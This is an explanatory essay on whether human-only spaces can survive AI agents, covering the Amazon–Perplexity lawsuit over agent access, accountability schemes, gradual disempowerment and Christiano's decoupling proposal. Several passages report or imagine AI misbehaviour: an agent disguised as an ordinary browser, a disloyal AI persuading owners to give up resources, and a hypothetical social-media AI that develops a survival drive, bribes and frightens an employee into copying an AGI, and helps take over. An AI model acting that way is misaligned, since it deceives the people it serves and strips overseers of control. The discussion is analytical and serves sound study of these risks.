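Many site owners think they should decide who uses their servers, whatever their customers want. Amazon has taken this claim to court. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately preventing it from identifying Comet's agent and of putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that the agent made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

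Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. It reasoned that the Assistant needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon put that order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August it threw the order out.

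The appeals court's decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and others had explained in a brief supporting Perplexity that the user's browser contacts Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. According to McCarthy, the judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

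The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the site directly. The court also left open contract claims and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon relied on those terms in September when it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, saying that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords.

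On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the judges believed, the August reasoning may not protect Perplexity.

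An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Pattison and colleagues agree that agents should operate openly, but reject the second demand. The comparison has some force, because a restaurant can reasonably refuse an app that delivers its food cold. But the appeals court thought Amazon's evidence of comparable harm was weak. The judges weren't convinced by Amazon's argument that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, or by its security concerns. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, so excluding rival agents helps it commercially whether or not they do any harm.

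Goldman expects no easy answer, because site owners need a right to refuse visitors so that they can fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim too much under it. If every site could enforce its own conditions against visitors, people could face serious legal trouble for breaking rules they had never read. The August ruling makes this more pressing because it treats the user as the person who enters the site. Accountable delegation needs somebody to be responsible, but here that could be a shopper who clicked "agree", even though the company that designed the agent may have had far more control over its behaviour.

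### Why sites can't count agents as they count people

A personhood credential works because nobody can easily produce a second body, but an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. Otsuka and colleagues note that thousands of copies with the same configuration may run at once, and conclude that enforcing a limit of one instance requires tying the agent to particular hardware. Even then the site would be counting machines, and a rich operator could buy more of them, which was also the weakness of Douceur's puzzles. "One agent, one vote" would therefore give the most votes to whoever could run the most copies.

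A useful limit has to attach to something harder to copy than an agent, such as the person. If a ticket site allows two tickets per agent, someone with a hundred agents can buy 200, whereas a limit of two per person holds them to two however many agents they use. This works only as well as the site's method for counting people, so it also works less well when people rent out their credentials.

A deposit works even if the site doesn't know who anyone is. Suppose owners have to put down $50 per agent and lose it if the agent breaks the rules. A hundred agents would tie up $5,000. If the site catches one in five abusive agents, an abusive agent costs its owner $10 on average. A spammer who expects to make $2 per agent would stay away, but a ticket tout who expects to make $40 would pay the deposit. Deposits are a poor way to protect votes, because a wealthy campaign could afford many more of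 them than an ordinary voter. The site also shouldn't be the sole judge of violations if it keeps the money.

The company that runs the agents would hold the licence. It might have to register, keep records of who ordered what, and stop customers who misuse the service. Sites could use signed requests to check which licence covered a visiting agent. A company with a million customers has much more to lose than one spammer, but taking away its licence would also cut off its honest customers. Licensing would be hard to enforce against someone who runs an open model at home, since no company operates the agent.

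### A different dividing line

Accountable delegation is still a form of segregation, because it has a rule that keeps out agents nobody answers for, a test based on signatures or credentials, and sanctions such as banning the responsible person. Unlike a human-only policy, it admits agents that somebody answers for. Shops, banks and airlines could adopt either policy, but they mostly care whether a transaction is genuine and somebody will pay. Accountable delegation is probably the better choice for them, because it can admit a blind customer's agent while limiting a ticket buyer who uses a hundred agents.

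Signed authorisation can't replace human-only rules in communities that exist so people can do something themselves. A signature from TomWikiAssist's operator would have shown whom to hold responsible, but Wikipedia's editors still wouldn't have wanted a machine to write the articles. Members of r/changemyview want to argue with a person, so an agent is no substitute even if someone has authorised it. Such communities could still use the signatures to recognise declared agents and turn them away.

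Signatures identify only the agents that choose to use them. Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser, and an agent working through a customer's own browser can look much like the customer. A shop has to give developers a reason to declare their agents, such as reliable access or a higher limit on requests, just as Reddit has to with its labels for permitted bots. The shop also has to treat unsigned agents worse, which requires a detector that can tell them from human customers.

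## Can human-only spaces last in an economy run by AI?

A forum that bars AI agents gives up little, because its members earn their living somewhere else. A company that refuses AI while its rivals use it may lose its customers, and a country that refuses may fall behind its neighbours. Some people therefore expect exclusion to become less common over the coming decades, even if every gate and credential works.

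### Why exclusion might erode

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI does a growing share of work better or more cheaply than people do.
2. Groups that use AI therefore gain more of what groups compete for, such as customers, money, votes and military strength.
3. Groups that refuse it shrink, give in, or come to depend on groups that use it.
4. Refusal therefore survives only where competition is weak, or where law or custom binds everyone.

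Suppose two regions start with equal economies. One uses AI freely and grows by 5% a year, while the other restricts it and grows by 2%. After 50 years, the restrictive region's share of their combined economy has fallen from 50% to 19%. But its own economy is 2.7 times as large as it was, so falling behind hasn't made its people poor. Falling behind hurts them only if they need something that goes to the highest bidder, such as land, or something that depends on relative strength, such as an army that can deter the other region.

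The Amish have refused much of modern technology for generations, and their numbers have grown for decades. But they don't have to defend a border, and American law accommodates them, for example by letting their children leave school after the eighth grade. A community that refuses AI inside a tolerant state would have similar protection, but a state that refuses AI would have to protect itself.

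Plenty of evidence shows that AI can do a growing list of tasks cheaply. The claim that refusal will therefore disappear is an inference, and recent experience among volunteers suggests otherwise. Wikipedia tightened its rules in March 2026, and r/opensource introduced its ban in October. But neither has to make a profit, so both could be cases of weak competition, which the argument allows for.

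*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to the institutions everyone lives under. It argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

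If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to serve people, because they no longer depend on human labour. People also have less deliberate control over the economy, since without wages they have little to spend. The loss of influence then spreads from one institution to others, as when a company that has replaced its staff uses the profits to lobby for rules that suit it. People could eventually lose all real influence without any AI having planned it. Anyone who resists handing work over to AI falls behind competitors who don't.

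On this view, a human-only space could survive but not matter much. Human culture might even thrive at the margins, in poetry circles and humans-only forums, while AI ran the banks and ministries. Kulveit and colleagues consider legal limits on AI's role but regard them mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them, because a country that acts alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

Their case is mostly argument, though history offers some support for the idea that rulers treat people better when they need them. Some oil-rich governments that hardly depend on their citizens' taxes are a worrying partial precedent. But those governments still need human officials and soldiers, so they can't show what happens when an institution needs no people.

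### Resistance and uneven adoption

People may not put up with this. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that every feedback loop in such accounts makes matters worse. Workers organise when they expect to lose their livelihoods. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811–12, and rioters smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues barely consider open conflict and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt.

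The history shows that people are likely to resist, but is much weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to form a bloc that defends it, so organised politics could speed up adoption as easily as slow it down.

A better example for the defenders of exclusion is the 2023 strike by Hollywood's writers, who demanded protective rules on AI. When a union reaches an agreement with all the big studios, no studio that keeps to it loses business to another signatory. The erosion argument makes an exception for a rule that binds everyone, and a union agreement can create one among the signatories without a world government. It doesn't bind studios that never signed, including foreign ones.

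Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread at the same speed everywhere. The European Union has long protected workers and regulated markets, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over deployment, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Early decisions can also be hard to undo, as with Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a fight between railway companies over how far apart to lay the rails. A law that reserved certain jobs for people might become just as entrenched once schools, courts and insurers had adapted to it.

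The railway comparison is imperfect, though, because a slightly inferior gauge doesn't get worse every year, whereas the disadvantage of refusing AI grows each time AI improves. Uneven adoption also creates the competition that the erosion argument relies on, since cautious countries have to trade with faster adopters and deter them. Jedlička makes a good case that the decline would be patchy and contested. But he offers his historical comparisons as a guide to what could happen, and they can't settle whether a cautious country would hold out for 50 years.

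### Letting AI do the competing

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend), set out a more hopeful possibility in 2021. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want, learn from each other and settle disagreements, from competition, in which they race to make money, run political campaigns or fight wars. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs win and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. Christiano fears that these pressures will derail deliberation as AI makes competition faster and more complicated.

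Two rivals could agree to stop competing until they had thought things through, but they would have to give up any economic development that might put one of them ahead, which is a lot to ask. Christiano's alternative is to separate competing from thinking. Each rival has a capable and loyal AI that earns money, provides protection and bargains on their behalf. The people take their time deciding what they want, then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have built up.

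If this worked, people could refuse AI in part of their lives without being outcompeted. A village could spend 20 years arguing about how to live, with no AI taking part, while its AIs outside supported it financially and kept intruders away. Christiano wants to keep competitive pressure out of the discussion, which doesn't require excluding every AI. He would let people delegate thinking to an AI once they trusted its judgement more than their own.

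The plan depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with loyal AI and similar resources have an equivalent one. The influence has to be flexible, meaning its holders can decide later what to use it for. If loyal AIs start with 90% of the world's resources and invest them as well as disloyal AIs invest the other 10%, the loyal AIs' owners should still have about 90% when they finish deciding how to use it.

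The assumption looks weakest against persuasion. A disloyal AI may find it easier to talk the owners into giving up their 90% than to outperform their AIs. The loyal AIs can't simply copy this strategy, because the disloyal AI has no human owner to persuade. Christiano himself worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Christiano also admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either side of his distinction. People need to hear from others to think well, but any conversation can be used to manipulate them. The rivals could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, or promise not to use certain kinds of manipulation. But if they separate, each has reason to fear that the other has turned hostile, which makes it hard to start talking again. He expects this to be messy and doesn't claim to have a clean answer.

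People shielded from competition may also reason badly. A community with poor habits of reasoning normally suffers for its mistakes, but decoupling would let it keep both its habits and its wealth. Christiano finds this a little scary but is still comfortable with decoupling on balance. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose comments inspired much of Christiano's thinking about persuasion, is more worried. He suspects that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that had them beat or impressed societies that didn't. Dai thought bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value, while Christiano guessed that avoidable mistakes would lose about 10% and harder ones another 10%. Neither had data, and it is hard to imagine what data would settle the question.

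Christiano disagrees most sharply with Kulveit and colleagues about property. Decoupling works only for people who own something that an AI can manage, which excludes people who live on wages and have no savings. It also works only if courts and police still protect the owners' property after the owners have stopped being useful to anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. The village's AIs could pay its bills for 20 years, but not if a government that no longer needed the villagers took the land in the fifth year.

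### A filter for every group

Groups might separate without planning to. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) quotes Dai's prediction that people will one day be unable to join any discussion without risking their values being hijacked, because software will produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience. Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation. He expected persuasion and the defences against it to improve gradually, leaving people somewhat worse at working out together what is true, but he didn't expect AI to drive the world insane.

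Kokotajlo describes several tools, including chatbots that befriend their targets and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. Ideological groups would use them on outsiders to win converts and on their own members to keep them loyal. Large groups would have more money and data to improve their tools, so he expected fewer, more powerful ideologies with fewer internal splits. He later accepted a reader's suggestion that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave.

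A personal guardian looks less reassuring in such a world. Suppose each of two political groups gives its members an AI filter that lets through 90% of arguments from its own side and 10% from the other. If both sides produce the same number of arguments, nine out of ten that members see will come from their own group. Some of the blocked arguments really are manipulative, so there are always examples to justify the filter. A member who wonders whether it blocks too much has to judge from the arguments it lets through.

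Members of a small group who know and trust each other could still deliberate well behind such a filter. But they would have trouble sharing what they had learned with anyone else, because other groups' filters would treat their messages like any other attempt at persuasion. Each group would have a kind of protected space, with AI filtering what comes in, but no way to settle disputes with other groups.

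*Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of more than 1,800 people in which conversations with language models substantially shifted their views on public events and voting. Such results support the claim that AI can persuade individuals, but they don't show that groups are retreating behind filters. Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs, which would help groups understand each other.

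### What each defence needs from the other

A human-only space still needs defending. Its members need working credentials, secure servers and someone to notice intruders, and if attackers use AI, the defenders will probably need it too. The village in Christiano's scheme also relies on AI for its income. So a community may have to depend on AI for nearly everything else to keep it out of its conversations for decades.

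Keeping agents from posting isn't enough if they can still read. Ten years of a support group's discussions can show an agent's operator what the members fear and whom they trust, and the operator can then approach them elsewhere. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore propose "AI-blind communications", which would limit agents' access to human social media. A forum could hide its discussions behind a login and a personhood credential, but then newcomers couldn't read them before joining, and a verified member could still let an agent copy everything.

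In return, guardians need people who can tell when a guardian is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a study of 670 people in which daily use of language models was associated with less independent thinking. The models may weaken people's judgement, or people who dislike working things out for themselves may use them more. They also cite experiments in which people using language models showed weaker activity in some brain regions than people searching for information themselves. That isn't surprising when a machine is helping with the task, and it doesn't show lasting harm. It is reasonable to worry that language models weaken judgement, but there is no long-term evidence yet.

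Human checks quickly lose their value as human judgement declines. Suppose 5% of the messages that a guardian blocks are legitimate, and reviewers look at 100 blocked messages chosen at random. If they recognise every wrongful block they see, the chance that they find none is 0.6%. If they recognise only one in five, the chance rises to 37%, so the guardian will often pass inspection.

Human-only spaces could help people keep that judgement in practice. A school could have pupils argue some questions without AI, and a city council could reach a view on a planning dispute before reading its AI's advice. Airline pilots practise flying by hand for a similar reason. These spaces would also let people compare decisions made with and without AI. If a council's aided decisions started to differ from its unaided ones in a consistent direction, somebody could investigate whether the AI was correcting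 the councillors' mistakes or steering them. No study has yet tested whether occasional practice is enough to keep people capable of supervising a guardian.

### Rules that bind everyone

A society-wide rule would remove much of the competitive penalty for refusing AI. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine such a rule in one of several stories about how AI might kill nearly everyone. They present the stories as possibilities to avoid and don't claim that any is inevitable.

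In this scenario, companies start selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which outperforms people in all essential economic work. The public finds it threatening, and a strong taboo develops against an AGI taking any action that affects a person without that person's prior consent. An AGI can make suggestions for a human to approve, or act freely in places where it affects only people who have agreed. Narrow AI, such as a system that only drives cars or only makes films, may still act in public on its own.

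The taboo then fails in stages. The line between general and narrow AI is a matter of judgement, so some operators pass off an AGI as narrow. The disguise limits what the AGI can do, because it mustn't seem too good at too many things. Other operators build "AGI facilities" that only consenting people may enter or contact. The AGIs inside run companies by giving instructions to human employees, many of whom realise that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it. These companies do better than ones that people really lead, so people entrust them with more and more decisions. Then a supposedly narrow social media AI, which has developed a desire to survive, bribes and frightens an employee into copying an AGI for it. The two systems take over, and the people who survive the war that follows live comfortably until the machines no longer need them.

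The story's ending depends on an AI acquiring its own goals and outmanoeuvring everyone, and a story is not evidence that this would happen. The middle is more plausible because it requires only ordinary commercial incentives. Nobody in the facilities breaks the rule against contact, the employees have consented, and a human carries out each action, yet the companies with the least human judgement still win. People can therefore follow the rule and still carry on the competition it was meant to restrain.

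Consent is also hard to define. An agent that buys the last concert ticket affects everyone behind it in the queue, and nobody could ask them all for consent. A workable rule would have to be limited to direct contact, such as messages, calls and encounters with robots.

*Artificial Influence* considers a ban on AI persuasion and finds a similar difficulty, because almost anything can persuade. Thailand's government supports Thai restaurants abroad, hoping to improve the country's image, and a recommendation system can change what people want without making an argument. A ban would therefore have to cover a large part of AI or leave many loopholes. Governments could instead license a few trusted organisations, but countries would be unlikely to accept each other as trusted users. If the rule applied only to companies, the power to persuade might shift to states and criminals.

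Enforcers would also have to deal with copying. Once thieves have a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they can spread copies across the internet, and openly released models can be copied without theft. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can look for centrifuges and uranium, which can't be copied like files.

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would demand of enforcers.

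| Rule | What enforcers would have to find out | Who would have to take part | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some jobs and decisions belong to people | Whether the person really decides | All serious competitors | A person who signs whatever the AI recommends |
| No general AI acts on people without consent | What each system can do and whom it affects | Everyone who runs a general AI | Calling the system narrow, or hiring people to act for it |
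| No AI persuasion | The purpose and effect of private conversations | Every country whose services reach the public | Foreign services, copied models, or sales talk presented as help |
| Two groups agree not to manipulate each other | What each group's AI tells the other group | Only those two groups | Manipulation too subtle for the agreement to define |

Banning AI persuasion would be the most intrusive option, because somebody would have to examine billions of private conversations. Only AI could do that, so the ban would need counter-AI on an enormous scale, and whoever ran the monitoring would learn what everyone was talking about. An agreement between two groups needs far less monitoring, but it protects them only from each other.

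Narrow rules about contact are more practical, and one already exists. American law has long required callers to get consent before most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this covers voices generated by AI. The regulator needs to establish whether the voice was artificial and whether the person agreed to the call, not how intelligent the system is or whether it changed anyone's mind. Phone companies' records can help trace the caller. A business that obeys the rule doesn't lose customers to law-abiding rivals, who must follow it too. Unwanted automated calls continue, though, partly because callers can work from abroad and display false numbers.
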